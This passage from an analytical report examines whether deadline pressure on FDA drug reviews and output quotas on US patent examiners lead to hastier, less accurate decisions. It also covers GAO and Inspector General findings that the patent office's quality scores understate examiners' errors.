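Two other features did predict new black-box warnings. Drugs that already had a black-box warning when the FDA approved them were 3.88 times more likely to receive another, usually for an unrelated danger. Priority drugs were 3.51 times more likely than standard drugs to receive a new one. According to RAPS, the researchers noted that doctors can accept more risk from drugs for more serious conditions.

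An initial black-box warning is a better candidate than priority status for the variable that Carpenter and colleagues missed, because their model already included priority status. A drug with a known serious danger probably needs longer negotiations over its label, which could push its approval towards the deadline, and it is also more likely to have safety problems later. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of drugs for rare diseases approved between 1999 and 2018, found that an initial black-box warning predicted later safety events.

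Schick, Miller and colleagues concluded that reviewers may not be able to foresee these later problems from the data they currently have. This goes further than their evidence, because they tested features that are easy to count, such as the number of patients in a trial. A reviewer with another month might notice something in the trial records that such variables do not capture. Their sample was also smaller than the 2012 study's, so they could easily have missed a moderate deadline effect.

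In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, FDA economists Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This comparison could easily miss harm from the deadlines, because only a minority of approvals came near one. Even if haste entirely explained Carpenter's corrected 2008 figures, the share of drugs with a severe problem would have risen only from about 5% to just under 8%. A comparison of 300 drugs from each period would usually miss a rise that small. The law also paid for more reviewers, and the problems they prevented may have offset some that the deadlines caused.

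### A separate study of drugs approved from 2001 to 2010

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), a separate academic team, also found the link in drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a quarter of them were approved within 60 days of the deadline. According to BMJ's summary, 71 of the products had at least one new safety event over a median follow-up of nearly 12 years. There were 123 events, including 61 black-box warnings and three withdrawals.

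Safety events were 1.9 times as frequent among products approved near a deadline as among the rest, with a 95% range of about 1.2 to 3.1. Both of Carpenter's studies found larger effects for severe problems, although this study also counted milder events. Fricker reports that the team was cautious and called for more research on the link.

Downing and colleagues also found that products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half as many safety events as those with longer reviews. A priority drug approved in its sixth month is both near its deadline and within the 200 days, and the two effects roughly cancel out (1.90 × 0.46 = 0.87). A short review is therefore not necessarily dangerous. The FDA may finish sooner when the evidence for a drug is clear.

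These studies all draw on overlapping sets of a few hundred drugs, so their findings are not independent. They also cover drugs approved before the 2012 renewal, which gave the FDA two more months for most of these reviews and added scheduled discussions with companies. If haste in the last weeks before a deadline did cause harm, those changes may have reduced it.

### Other explanations for the link

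Nobody assigned these drugs to approval dates at random, so the near-deadline drugs may have been riskier to begin with, perhaps because difficult cases take longer to decide. But difficulty alone does not fit the findings perfectly, because the comparison group in Carpenter's studies also includes drugs approved after the deadline. Those presumably include some of the hardest cases, which should have raised the group's rate of problems if difficulty were the full explanation.

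Carpenter and colleagues counted months from the first submission, so a drug approved after a refusal and a second round of review counts as approved "at other times", even if reviewers were hurrying to meet its second deadline. The study therefore partly compares drugs that passed in one round with drugs whose makers had to return with more evidence or a better label. If the second group proved safer, the reason may be the extra round of work rather than less deadline pressure.

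A drug's popularity could also explain the link between deadline approvals and later warnings. Begosh and colleagues found that drugs with more early prescriptions were more likely to receive a black-box warning, and the main model in the 2012 study had no measure of how many people used each drug. If investors and patient groups press hardest for a decision on drugs with large markets, those drugs may be approved by the deadline more often and then receive more warnings because more people take them.

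None of this evidence includes rejected drugs, so researchers also cannot tell whether the FDA lowers its standard as a deadline approaches or keeps the same standard but makes more mistakes, wrongly approving some drugs and wrongly rejecting others.

Some causal effect still seems more likely than not, mainly because a separate team found a similar link in a partly different set of products. But the odds ratio of 6.92 for withdrawals is probably much too high an estimate of it.

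### Informal deadlines at the end of the year

The user-fee deadline falls on a different date for each application, so it cannot explain why approvals also bunch at certain times of the year. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 American approvals between 1980 and 2016, and 4,871 in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea up to 2014.

December had 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% in the other countries, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. In the United States, the last ten or eleven days of the month also had about 45% more approvals than either of the earlier ten-day periods. The difference was about 50% elsewhere.

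Approvals also rose before national holidays. American approvals increased in the week before Thanksgiving, while approvals in other countries did not. In the three Asian countries, approvals increased in the week before Lunar New Year. That increase was only marginally significant, however, and Japan, one of the three, officially celebrates the new year on 1 January.

Cohen and colleagues call this "desk-clearing", meaning that regulators want to finish outstanding work before a natural break. Formal goals do not easily explain it, because the FDA reports its annual output for a fiscal year that ends in September, and a push to impress Congress should produce a peak then. Patent examiners, who do have formal quotas, show similar peaks at the end of their quarters.

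Cohen and colleagues suspect that regulators lean towards approving drugs to finish pending applications, although rejecting them would also finish the work. The number of new drugs approved each year is a visible sign of productivity. Companies and patients also object to a rejection at once, while the harm from a bad approval takes longer to appear.

### Whether December drugs are more dangerous

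Cohen and colleagues measured safety by counting doctors', patients' and companies' reports of suspected side effects. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. Drugs approved at the end of a month also had more reports. The December difference was larger in years when December had an unusually large share of approvals, which fits the idea that a heavier year-end workload leads to hastier reviews.

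Cohen and colleagues had better data than the earlier studies for testing whether popularity explained the December effect. When they added prescription numbers from a national survey to their American analysis, the effect remained. They also checked whether regulators were saving complicated drugs for the end of the year. Drugs approved in December were no more likely to have an unusual chemical structure or a new biological target, and they had not spent longer under review.

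Lunar New Year is not a national holiday in the United States, so American drugs approved in the week before it should have no more safety problems than other drugs. In the same study, these drugs had a normal total number of side-effect reports, but an appendix table on serious events shows that they had about two-thirds more reports of deaths than other drugs. That excess is larger than the one for December, and desk-clearing cannot explain it. The method evidently detects differences unrelated to haste between groups of drugs.

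One busy week also seems unlikely to explain the size of the Thanksgiving result. American drugs approved in the week before the holiday had about 2.4 times as many reports as other drugs, and a few unusual or widely used drugs could account for much of that difference.

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether companies timed their applications to get a lenient December review. They worked out the FDA's deadline for each drug and found no surge of deadlines in December, which counts against strategic timing. The drugs due in December had slightly fewer side-effect reports than the rest. If December haste were harmful, they should have had somewhat more, because they were presumably more likely to be decided in December. This comparison best separates the date of a decision from the nature of the drug. It shows no sign of harm, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule it out.

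### The estimate of 1,400 to 9,000 deaths

Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed December reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. The lower figure assumes that drugs approved in December had 20% more reports of side effects than drugs approved at other times, which had about 1,200 each. That adds 240 reports for each December drug, or about 18,500 in total, since regulators there approved an average of 77 drugs each December. In the United States, 7.6% of reports involved a death, and applying that share to the total gives about 1,400 deaths. Less cautious assumptions produce the higher figure.

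The calculation is cautious in assuming that regulators would have approved the same drugs after a careful review, only with better labels and doses. But the true number of deaths due to haste could still be lower than 1,400. A report that mentions a death records someone's suspicion that the drug was involved, and many of the patients were already seriously ill. The calculation also attributes the whole 20% excess to haste. The American estimate behind that percentage is only marginally significant, with a 95% range from roughly zero to 50%, which by the same calculation would mean anywhere from no deaths to about 3,600.

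Doctors leave many side effects unreported, which lowers the estimate. It also leaves out the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that faster reviews could do more good than harm if regulators are normally too cautious. But they point out that this would justify relaxing the standard all year, not only in the last weeks of December.

### Two remedies for year-end surges

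Their first proposal is to smooth approvals over time. For example, a regulator could be barred from approving more than twice as many drugs in one month as it averaged over the previous 11. If December has 15% of approvals in the United States, the other months average 7.7% each. A typical December is therefore already just under the limit, which would restrict approvals only in years with an unusually busy December. In the other countries, where December has nearly three times as many approvals as the average month, the limit would restrict them regularly.

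A stricter limit would make some patients wait until January for a drug that was ready in December. The delay would improve safety only if reviewers used the time to check more. They might also hurry in November instead of December.

The second proposal is a "holding tank". Drugs approved at the end of a month or year, or just before a long holiday, would not go on sale until the regulator had given them a final check after the busy period, for example in early January. This adds scrutiny directly, but including every month-end approval would delay about two-fifths of American drugs. Limiting the rule to December would affect about 15%.

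The FDA could also use a holding tank, in which reviewers take a second look at drugs approved near a deadline, to find out whether haste is the problem. If reviewers gave the same second look to some drugs approved at quieter times, the agency could compare how often each group needed a different dose, a stronger warning or a different decision. The comparison would take months, whereas withdrawals and new warnings often take years to appear.

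## Output quotas and examination time at the US patent office

The studies of drug deadlines could not settle whether hurried reviews caused later safety problems, partly because nobody assigned drugs to approval dates at random. Records from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) offer a much cleaner test of what reviewers do when they have less time, although the office does not review safety. Supervisors assign applications almost at random within a small group of examiners who cover the same technology, and written rules set the number of hours for each case. The office also decides hundreds of thousands of cases a year, while the drug studies had only a few hundred.

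The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner must grant the patent unless they can find and explain a ground for refusal. Examiners who are short of time should therefore approve more applications that ought to be refused.

A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention for up to 20 years. If the office grants one for something already known or obvious, buyers may pay higher prices, and competitors may have to pay licence fees or go to court. But slow decisions also hurt inventors, who find it harder to license a technology or launch a product while they wait.

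### How the quota works

An application describes the invention and lists "claims", which define what the patent would cover. The examiner searches the "prior art" (earlier patents, scientific articles and other publications) to check that the claimed invention is new and not obvious. Obviousness usually takes longer to assess. A single earlier document that describes the invention can show that it isn't new, but to show that it is obvious, the examiner often has to draw on several documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them.

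The examiner then sends the applicant a "first action", a letter that accepts or rejects the claims. Most applicants receive a rejection. They can amend their claims or argue against the rejection, and the examiner then reviews the application again.

Examiners earn credits called counts for each step in examining an application. An application is worth two counts in total, of which the first action earns 1.25 and later steps earn up to 0.5 each. The office converts counts into hours by dividing a base time for each technology by a seniority factor, so senior examiners get less time for the same application.

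The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses fishing lures as an example in *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality Challenges* (2025). The report lists 16.6 hours for one examiner and 30.2 for a junior one. These times match the factors for the standard and lowest grades. The other two rows apply the same formula to the factors in USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025). GS stands for General Schedule, the federal pay scale.

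| Examiner's grade | Seniority factor | Hours for a fishing lure |
|---|---|---|
| GS-5, the most junior | 0.55 | 30.2 |
| GS-12, the standard grade | 1.0 | 16.6 |
| GS-14, with full authority to sign decisions | 1.35 | 12.3 |
| GS-15, from fiscal year 2026 | 1.45 | 11.4 |

The office's slides list the lowest base time as about 19 hours, so GAO's figure may not match the current schedule. A base of 19 hours would raise every time in the table by about 14% without changing their ratios.

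In the 2025 fiscal year, examiners spent about 77% of each 80-hour fortnight, or roughly 62 hours, examining applications. By GAO's figures, a GS-14 examiner who worked only on fishing lures would have to finish five applications in that time, and a GS-5 examiner two. Examiners can spend longer on one application if they make up the time on others. They can earn bonuses for exceeding the quota and lose their jobs for missing it.

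### What examiners do with less time

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2014), the law professors Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman used promotions to study the effect of examination time. Each promotion cuts an examiner's hours per application by about 10% to 15%, and an examiner who rises from GS-7 to GS-14 ends up with roughly half the time. The study followed about 9,000 examiners through such promotions, using data on 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012.

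The table shows the hours for an application in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the estimated change in an examiner's grant rate across all fields. The last column also accounts for the examiner's years at the office.

| Grade | Hours | Change in grant rate since GS-7 | Same, adjusted for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +2.8 points | +1.2 points |
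| GS-11 | 35.1 | +6.4 | +1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | +10.2 | +3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +13.5 | +5.0 |
| GS-13, with partial signing authority | 25.3 | +16.1 | +7.7 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +19.0 | +10.8 |

The grant rate rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model, as examination time halved. The lowest estimate comes from a smaller group of examiners who were promoted through every grade during the study. Examiners granted about 68% of applications overall, so even the lowest estimate is a substantial change.

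Frakes and Wasserman calculated that if every examiner had as much time as a GS-7 examiner, the patent office would issue about 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year. They based that range on the largest estimate, and it would be considerably lower if they had used the experience-adjusted figures.

The examiners also seem to have searched less. The share of a patent's cited prior art that came from the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 4 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, from an average of about 55%. Obviousness fell as a share of the grounds for rejection by 4.4 points, from an average of 45%. These changes are modest beside the rise in grants, but the measures are crude. They record whether an examiner raised obviousness, but not how many claims the objection covered or how strong it was.

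Frakes and Wasserman (2017) later published the study in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* with the same conclusions about weaker scrutiny, higher grant rates and below-average patents.

### Whether the extra patents were mistakes

A higher grant rate does not by itself show which decisions were wrong. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners usually decide correctly when given enough time, which is plausible but needs separate evidence.

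Their first evidence was that owners were less likely to keep paying the fees on patents from higher-grade examiners. Patents granted at GS-14 were 42 percentage points less likely than those granted at GS-7 to remain in force after eight years. The extra patents granted at higher grades cannot explain all of this drop. If the grant rate rose from about 54% to 73%, the extra patents would make up only about a quarter of the total, so even if their owners had abandoned every one, the renewal rate would have fallen by at most 26 points. Something else must have affected renewals, so the renewal rates are weak evidence about the effect of examination time.

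Decisions by foreign patent offices are a better check. Many American applicants also apply in Europe and Japan, where the legal standards are similar and the offices invest more in each examination. Frakes and Wasserman's later *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* compares about 172,000 American patents with the outcomes of matching foreign applications. The foreign approval rate was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted by GS-7 examiners (95% range about 3 to 11 points). Foreign offices make mistakes too, but the gap is good evidence that the extra grants included false approvals.

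### Separating time from experience and supervision

Promoted examiners are also older, better paid and more experienced. Frakes and Wasserman could separate experience from promotion because examiners spend different lengths of time at each grade, especially from GS-12 upwards. The grant rate jumped at each promotion and eventually fell as examiners stayed at the same grade. By their ninth year at GS-14, examiners had a grant rate about 7 percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. If experience made examiners more lenient, the rate should have kept rising. Examiners also receive pay rises within a grade, so higher pay probably doesn't explain the jumps.

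Supervision is harder to rule out. Until GS-13, a more senior examiner has to approve every decision. The next promotion lets examiners sign their own first actions, and at GS-14 they can sign everything. Frakes and Wasserman point out that grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which did not change the formal rules on supervision. Rejections for obviousness, which take the most time, also fell more consistently than other kinds, while rejections because an invention was useless or ineligible for a patent, which need no search, did not fall at all. Laziness alone would give examiners little reason to cut back so selectively.

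Even so, lighter supervision probably explains part of the rise. The two promotions that loosened supervision cut examination time by only about 8% each but raised the experience-adjusted grant rate by 2.7 and 3.1 points. The promotion from GS-12 to GS-13 cut time by 13% and raised the rate by only 1.8 points. Each lost hour may also matter more when fewer remain. In either case, the full 10.8 points is probably too high an estimate of the effect of time alone.

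### Rushed work at the end of a quota period

Examiners have to earn their counts by the end of each fortnight, but they can make up any shortfall by the end of the quarter. Frakes and Wasserman (2016), in *Procrastination in the Workplace*, found that examiners completed nearly half of all first actions on the last day of a quota period. If the work had been spread evenly over ten working days, that day would have accounted for 10%. The peaks grew larger towards the end of each quarter.

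During this rush, examiners were about 10 percentage points less likely to grant an application at the first action on the last day than on other days, a drop of nearly 90%. A first rejection earns credit immediately and gives the examiner another chance to look at the application, while a mistaken grant is hard to undo. An examiner who is short of time that day can therefore gain more by rejecting the application, but one who is short of time for the whole case must eventually justify a refusal or grant the patent.

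Most of the hurried rejections did not last. Applications that received a first action on the last day were only 1.8 percentage points less likely to succeed in the end, and the resulting patents were slightly less likely to win approval in both Europe and Japan. The main harm was delay, as these applications took about 50 days longer. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that rushing to meet the quota may have caused as much as 17% of the growth in the backlog.

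In 2011 the office added bonuses based on the average number of days examiners took to complete their reviews. *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2024) found that the share of first actions completed on the last day promptly fell by about half. The difference in grant rates between the last day and other days almost disappeared.

To measure the effect on the whole process, they compared GS-14 examiners with lower-grade examiners. The lower-grade examiners had less to gain from the bonuses because their credit depended on when a supervisor approved their work. Examination sped up in the GS-14 group relative to the others, and the group's decisions agreed with the European office's as often as before. This is strong evidence that a speed target can reduce delay without reducing accuracy. The new bonuses encouraged examiners to start work sooner but did not cut the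 hours they received for each application.

The evidence for procrastination itself is less certain. Bunching increased when examiners began working from home, which fits a lack of self-discipline. But Frakes and Wasserman accept that some examiners may have saved difficult applications for the last day and rejected them to get more time.

### Patents that delay generic drugs

Examination time may matter most for drug patents. Companies often patent a drug's active ingredient first and later apply for "secondary" patents on features such as a slow-release tablet. These patents can keep cheaper generic versions off the market after the original patent expires.

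Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, tested whether the European office had approved the same inventions. For secondary patents, the European approval rate fell by roughly 10 percentage points soon after the American examiner's promotion. They found no such drop for patents on active ingredients, which examiners can check more quickly because chemical structures are easier to search for. This difference is consistent with examiners having too little time, but the sample of active-ingredient patents was small and the difference could be due to chance.

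In the first version of the study, Frakes and Wasserman also report that the European approval rate recovered after about two quarters, although the examiner still had fewer hours. Examiners may learn to work within the shorter time, so some of the damage from a cut could be temporary. They may also have relaxed briefly after being promoted, which would have lowered the rate regardless of how much time they had.

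In February 2010 the office gave examiners of every grade two more hours per application. Frakes and Wasserman report in *Online Appendix to Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* that the European approval rate for secondary drug patents then rose by 9 or 10 percentage points. Because the extra time did not depend on promotion, the rise supports the view that time matters. However, there was no comparison group, and the 95% range runs from about zero to 20 points.

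Frakes and Wasserman also estimated what would happen if examiners had 50% more time for one year's secondary drug applications. Generic versions would arrive a combined 16.9 years sooner across all the affected drugs, and consumers would save far more than the extra examination would cost. But if companies expect to earn less from new drugs, they may develop fewer of them. Whether the extra time would be worthwhile overall depends on the size of that loss.

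### Whether more examination is worth the cost

Mark Lemley, another law professor, argued in a 2001 article, *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, that the office was right to limit its examinations because few patents ever matter enough for anyone to license them or sue over them. It may therefore be cheaper to let the courts examine those few closely than to review every application thoroughly. Patent lawsuits are rare. According to GAO, companies and inventors filed about 3,900 in federal district courts in 2024, and the office granted about 365,000 patents that fiscal year.

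Lemley had to guess how doubling examination time would affect the number of patents and lawsuits. Frakes and Wasserman replaced his guesses with estimates from their data on examiner promotions.

| Effect of doubling examination time | Lemley's assumption | Frakes and Wasserman's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Patents issued | 10% fewer | 27% fewer |
| Litigation costs | 10% lower | 44% lower |
| Applicants' legal fees | Twice as high | Possibly lower |

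"Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office" estimates that the extra examiner time would cost $660 million a year but would save $904 million: $491 million in court cases, $112 million in challenges before the patent office's own trial board and $301 million in applicants' legal fees.

The result depends heavily on the last item, legal fees. Frakes and Wasserman expect these to fall because more thorough examiners would need fewer rounds of argument with applicants. If fees stayed the same, the savings would be $603 million, slightly less than the cost. Frakes and Wasserman make this more cautious assumption in their direct comparison with Lemley. The choice is therefore close on administrative costs alone.

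Their total leaves out the damage that invalid patents do to prices and competition, which could easily make more examination worthwhile. It also leaves out any harm from wrongly refusing patents. The office would need many more examiners to double examination time without lengthening the queue. With the same staff, it would decide about half as many applications, and more than a million were already waiting in 2021.

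Some critics doubt that examiners would use extra time well. *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) found that examiners and applicants in drug cases often copied and pasted earlier arguments, so more hours alone might change little. The article recommends closer early examination of the drug patents most likely to end up in court, which the office can identify in advance. An earlier commentary, *Frakes & Wasserman on Time Crunched* (2014), raised the possibility of replacing some time-consuming legal tests with clearer rules.

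USPTO officials also told GAO that extra time brings diminishing returns and that applicants are generally satisfied with the speed and quality of examination. The first point may be true, but applicants' satisfaction is poor evidence of accuracy, because applicants want patents and the people harmed by an invalid one are usually competitors and customers.

Limited money is probably best spent on adding examination time selectively. Frakes and Wasserman suggest giving the largest increases to senior examiners, who have the least time per application and decide most cases. Extra time for secondary drug patents also looks promising.

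Lemley's argument is much weaker for safety reviews. A court can invalidate a bad patent, and much of the harm it causes is financial, but a later check cannot undo an injury from a dangerous drug or a reactor accident.

### How applicants can exploit a short second review

GAO held six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly selected examiners. In most of the groups, examiners said they often could not complete a thorough search in the time they had. Some also accused applicants of taking advantage of the way the office awards credit.

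The office gives most of the credit for the first action because it wants examiners to find problems early. An applicant can rewrite the claims so heavily after a rejection that the examiner has to start again, but the examiner still gets only the smaller credit for a second review. One examiner put the time for a final rejection at four hours. That fits GAO's fishing-lure example, in which half a count is worth about four hours at the standard grade and three at GS-14.

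In the office's survey of examiners from the final quarter of fiscal year 2023 (July to September), some described applicants who first filed very broad claims that hid the real invention and then amended them heavily. These examiners believed the applicants wanted to force the office to grant a patent. USPTO officials acknowledged the practice but said that applicants may not know at first whether an invention will sell, and may wait until its value is clear before paying a lawyer to write careful claims.

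Both explanations could be true for different applicants. The examiners' accounts do not show how often applicants deliberately exploit the system, and examiners have their own reasons to ask for more time. Whatever the applicant's motive, a largely new set of claims needs a new search, and an examiner without time for one may miss a document that would justify a refusal.

### More time in 2019 and higher targets in 2026

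The office set most of its time allocations in 1976 and left them largely unchanged for decades, apart from adding two hours in 2010. It gave examiners more time for some technologies in March 2018 and increased examination time by about 9% in 2019, slightly less than the cut an examiner usually receives at a single promotion. Meanwhile, the number of patents an examiner might have to search grew from just under 9 million at the start of 2015 to more than 12 million in 2024. Better search tools may have offset some of that growth, but examiners in GAO's focus groups still described time as a central problem.

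According to USPTO, the performance plan for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, requires an examiner to meet 100% of the output quota for a "fully successful" rating, up from 95%. An examiner who used to aim for the minimum must therefore spend about 5% less time on each application. If the relationship between time and grants in Frakes and Wasserman's study still holds, that would raise those examiners' grant rates by roughly one percentage point. Examiners who already met the full quota would see no change.

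GS-15 examiners face a larger increase because their seniority factor also rose, from 1.35 to 1.45. For those who worked at the old minimum, the two changes together cut the time per application by about 12%, similar to the cut that comes with a promotion. However, GS-15 examiners handled only about 3% of the decisions in Frakes and Wasserman's cost estimates.

The plan also reduced the credit for interviews, in which an examiner discusses an application with the applicant or a lawyer. Examiners used to receive an extra hour for each interview. They now receive one hour per new application or request for continued examination, and need a supervisor's approval for more. This may discourage some useful conversations, but probably not many, because in fiscal year 2025 examiners averaged only six interviews for every ten applications that they finished or that applicants refiled.

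Some changes favour quality over speed. Output and quality now each count for 40% of an examiner's rating, up from 30%, while the weight on handling cases within set time limits has fallen from 30% to 10%. Supervisors must carry out at least four in-depth checks of each examiner's work every quarter, twice as many as before. They must also check the main claims in every first action by a senior examiner before it goes to the applicant. This second requirement doesn't cover senior examiners' later actions, so supervisors see a hurried second review only if they happen to choose it for an in-depth check.

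## How the patent office's quality scores understate errors

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer can reward speed more safely if it also measures quality well. The patent office measures quality in two ways. Supervisors check a few of each examiner's decisions and use the results in the examiner's annual rating. A central unit, the Office of Patent Quality Assurance, checks a random sample of decisions from the whole agency, and USPTO reports those results to Congress. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2025), the audit that gathered examiners' complaints about time, found serious faults in both checks.

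### How an examiner can pass with eight faulty reviews out of eight

Each letter in which an examiner accepts or rejects claims is an "office action", and the average examiner issues about 140 a year. In the years that GAO studied, supervisors had to review at least two actions per examiner each quarter, or eight a year. They looked for a "clear error", meaning a failure to comply with the office's standards that nobody could justify in the circumstances. For examiners at grade GS-12 and above, the office then calculated:

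error rate = reviewed actions with a clear error ÷ all actions issued that year

An examiner passed if the rate was no higher than 6.49%.

The usual way to estimate an error rate is to divide the errors found by the number of actions reviewed. Dividing by all the actions issued treats the 132 that the supervisor did not review as free of error. Even if all eight reviewed actions contain errors, the rate is 8 ÷ 140, or 5.7%, and the examiner passes. About half of the examiners with full signing authority had exactly eight reviews in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, according to GAO, so those with average output could not fail.

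The formula also understates more ordinary error rates. Suppose an examiner makes a clear error in a quarter of all actions. Eight reviews of randomly chosen actions would find two such errors on average, giving a score of 1.4%.

Working faster also improves an examiner's score. An examiner with eight faulty reviews would fail with an error rate of 6.7% after issuing 120 actions, but would pass after issuing 140. The quality measure therefore adds to the pressure from the output quota when it should offset it.

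### Errors that supervisors leave out

Under the office's guidance, supervisors can choose which actions to review in any way they like. Some parts of the office expect random selection, and software is available to help with it. But one examiner told GAO that their supervisor let them pick the actions to be reviewed, so the examiner took particular care over those. An examiner who can do this can rush the rest of their work without lowering their score.

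Supervisors can also leave an error out of the score and coach the examiner instead. Officials with experience of these reviews told GAO that they usually do this the first one or two times an examiner makes a particular mistake, because penalising every error can discourage people more than it helps them. This is sensible as training, but the office also uses the scores to judge how well examiners follow its standards. Supervisors could record every error and decide separately which ones to penalise.

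Several errors in one action count as a single error. This fault is less serious, since it is reasonable to measure the number of faulty decisions, but it hides how bad the worst decisions are.

In fiscal year 2023, about 84% of examiners received a quality rating of "outstanding" or "commendable". The Commerce Department, which oversees the patent office, reserves "outstanding" for "rare, high-quality performance". The patent office had made both ratings easier to earn in 2022 by raising the error rates it allowed for them. These ratings do little to distinguish careful examiners from careless ones, though they don't prove that the work is poor.

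### Why examiners put output first

Output and quality have had equal weight in examiners' ratings since fiscal year 2021, but examiners in most of GAO's focus groups said the office cared more about output. One said an examiner could get "dinged for quality" and be fine, but that anyone who missed the output target was "gone from the job". Examiners could earn bonuses for output and timeliness but not for quality.

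The scoring rules support what these examiners said. An hour spent on another application immediately adds to an examiner's output. The same hour spent on a more thorough search helps the quality score only if it prevents an error that the supervisor would have counted in one of the few actions they review. Even then, it will rarely change the examiner's rating. Examiners can therefore have a much stronger incentive to raise output than quality, even though the two have equal weight.

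### How the central reviews miss errors

The central unit's figures are much better evidence. The unit reviews about 12,000 randomly selected actions a year, roughly 1% of the total, and calculates its rates from those reviews. Its main weakness is how it corrects its own reviewers' mistakes.

GAO found 41 reviews that the unit had reopened and changed between October 2020 and May 2024, not counting technical corrections. In 39 of them, the result changed from non-compliant to compliant. The formal record contained no reason for 30 of the 41 changes. The unit carried out roughly 44,000 reviews in that period, so the 39 changes would directly raise the published compliance rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

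The reviews that the unit didn't reopen matter more, because removing false objections without also finding missed errors can make the estimate worse. Suppose 200 of 1,000 actions contain errors, and reviewers miss 20 of these but wrongly object to 20 sound actions. They report 200 errors, the right total, because the two kinds of mistake cancel out. If a second check covers only the objections and removes the 20 false ones, the total falls to 180, which is 20 too low.

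Officials gave GAO several reasons for concentrating on objections. The unit has a policy of not raising new problems once it has shared a review with the technology centre (the division that handled the application). The centres also have little reason to report errors the unit missed, because that would lower their own results.

The unit's test for unusual reviewers was also flawed because it could not flag anyone for being too lenient, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Needs to Strengthen Its Patent Examination Quality Review Program* (2025). The test flagged reviewers whose rate of objections was more than three standard deviations from the average. The average was so low that three standard deviations below it was a negative number, and a reviewer's rate cannot fall below zero.

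One reviewer objected to only 3 of 231 actions on grounds of obviousness, a rate of 1.3% compared with an average of about 11%. At the average rate, the reviewer would have objected to about 25, and chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large. Eight of the unit's 62 reviewers had significantly low rates in at least two of the three years the inspectors studied, and the unit audited none of them. Some may have handled technologies in which examiners make fewer mistakes, but the unit could not know that without rechecking their work.

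USPTO defended its focus on objections in its reply to the Office of Inspector General. When a central reviewer finds an action compliant, the reviewer agrees with an examiner with full signing authority who has already approved it, whereas an objection is a disagreement that somebody has to settle. That is a fair reason to spend more effort on objections, but two people can miss the same document, especially if both are short of time. An earlier study by the research organisation MITRE, published by the inspectors, found that central reviewers also faced time limits.

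### Why four high scores can hide a lower one

USPTO's annual report gives a separate compliance rate for each of four legal requirements: the invention must be eligible for a patent, new, not obvious and clearly described. In fiscal year 2023, these rates ranged from 92% to 98%, but only 84% of the actions complied with all four, according to GAO.

Both sets of figures can be correct because different actions fail different requirements. If 8 of 100 actions fail one requirement, 5 fail another, and 3 and 2 fail the remaining two, the separate compliance rates are 92%, 95%, 97% and 98%. The share of actions that comply fully could then be as high as 92%, if all the failures occurred in the same 8 actions, or as low as 82%, if no action failed more than one requirement. The real figure of 84% suggests that few actions failed more than one.

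A reader who saw only the separate rates might think that about one action in 20 was faulty, when it was about one in six. The office calculated the joint rate and published it in downloadable data, but set no goal for it. The faulty actions include mistaken rejections as well as mistaken approvals, so the joint rate does not mean that 16% of patents are invalid.

The joint rate also leaves out "double patenting", in which an applicant receives a second patent for the same invention or an obvious variation of it. This can prolong a monopoly, and critics say drug companies in particular benefit from it. It mainly occurs in continuing applications, which build on an applicant's earlier ones and make up almost a quarter of the total. The table shows how much the error rate depends on which errors the office counts and where it looks for them.

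| What the figure covers | Actions with an error |
|---|---|
| Each legal requirement separately, 2023 | 2% to 8% |
| Any of the four requirements, 2023 | 16% |
| Any of the four, continuing applications only, 2021–2023 | About 17% |
| The same, with double patenting included | About 25% |
| Approvals in large families of related applications, 2022–2023 | Almost 39% |

The last figure comes from special reviews that targeted difficult cases, so it is weak evidence about patents in general. The USPTO left these results out of its annual reports because the yearly samples were small. It stopped the reviews after about 2,500 and promised to publish the findings once it had evaluated them.

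### Errors that the office found but did not fix

A quality check can still do some good if the office corrects the errors that the check finds. The Office of Inspector General examined whether supervisors had corrected such errors, using a random sample of 65 actions that the central unit had found to contain an error, all on continuing applications. Supervisors had not corrected 23 of them, or 35% (90% range 26% to 45%). In ten cases, the office had issued a patent even though the central reviewer had found that the examiner should have rejected a claim.

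Eleven of the 23 uncorrected actions broke at least one of the four main requirements. In eight of those, the technology centre had agreed that there was an error but did not correct it. The office's computer system blocks approvals with such errors, but any manager in the centre can remove the block.

The technology centres said that some errors needed no correction because the applicant had since amended or cancelled the claim. That may resolve a mistaken approval, but if the mistake was a rejection, the applicant may have given up protection that the law allowed.

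The inspectors also found no evidence that supervisors had coached the examiner on 51 of the 65 errors. This weakens the argument that errors should be left out of examiners' scores because coaching works better. Supervisors may have coached some examiners without recording it, and USPTO replied that supervisors regularly discuss quality problems with examiners and had logged more than 68,000 reviews in fiscal year 2023. But the office could not show that most of the examiners who made these errors had learned from them.

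### The office's reply to GAO

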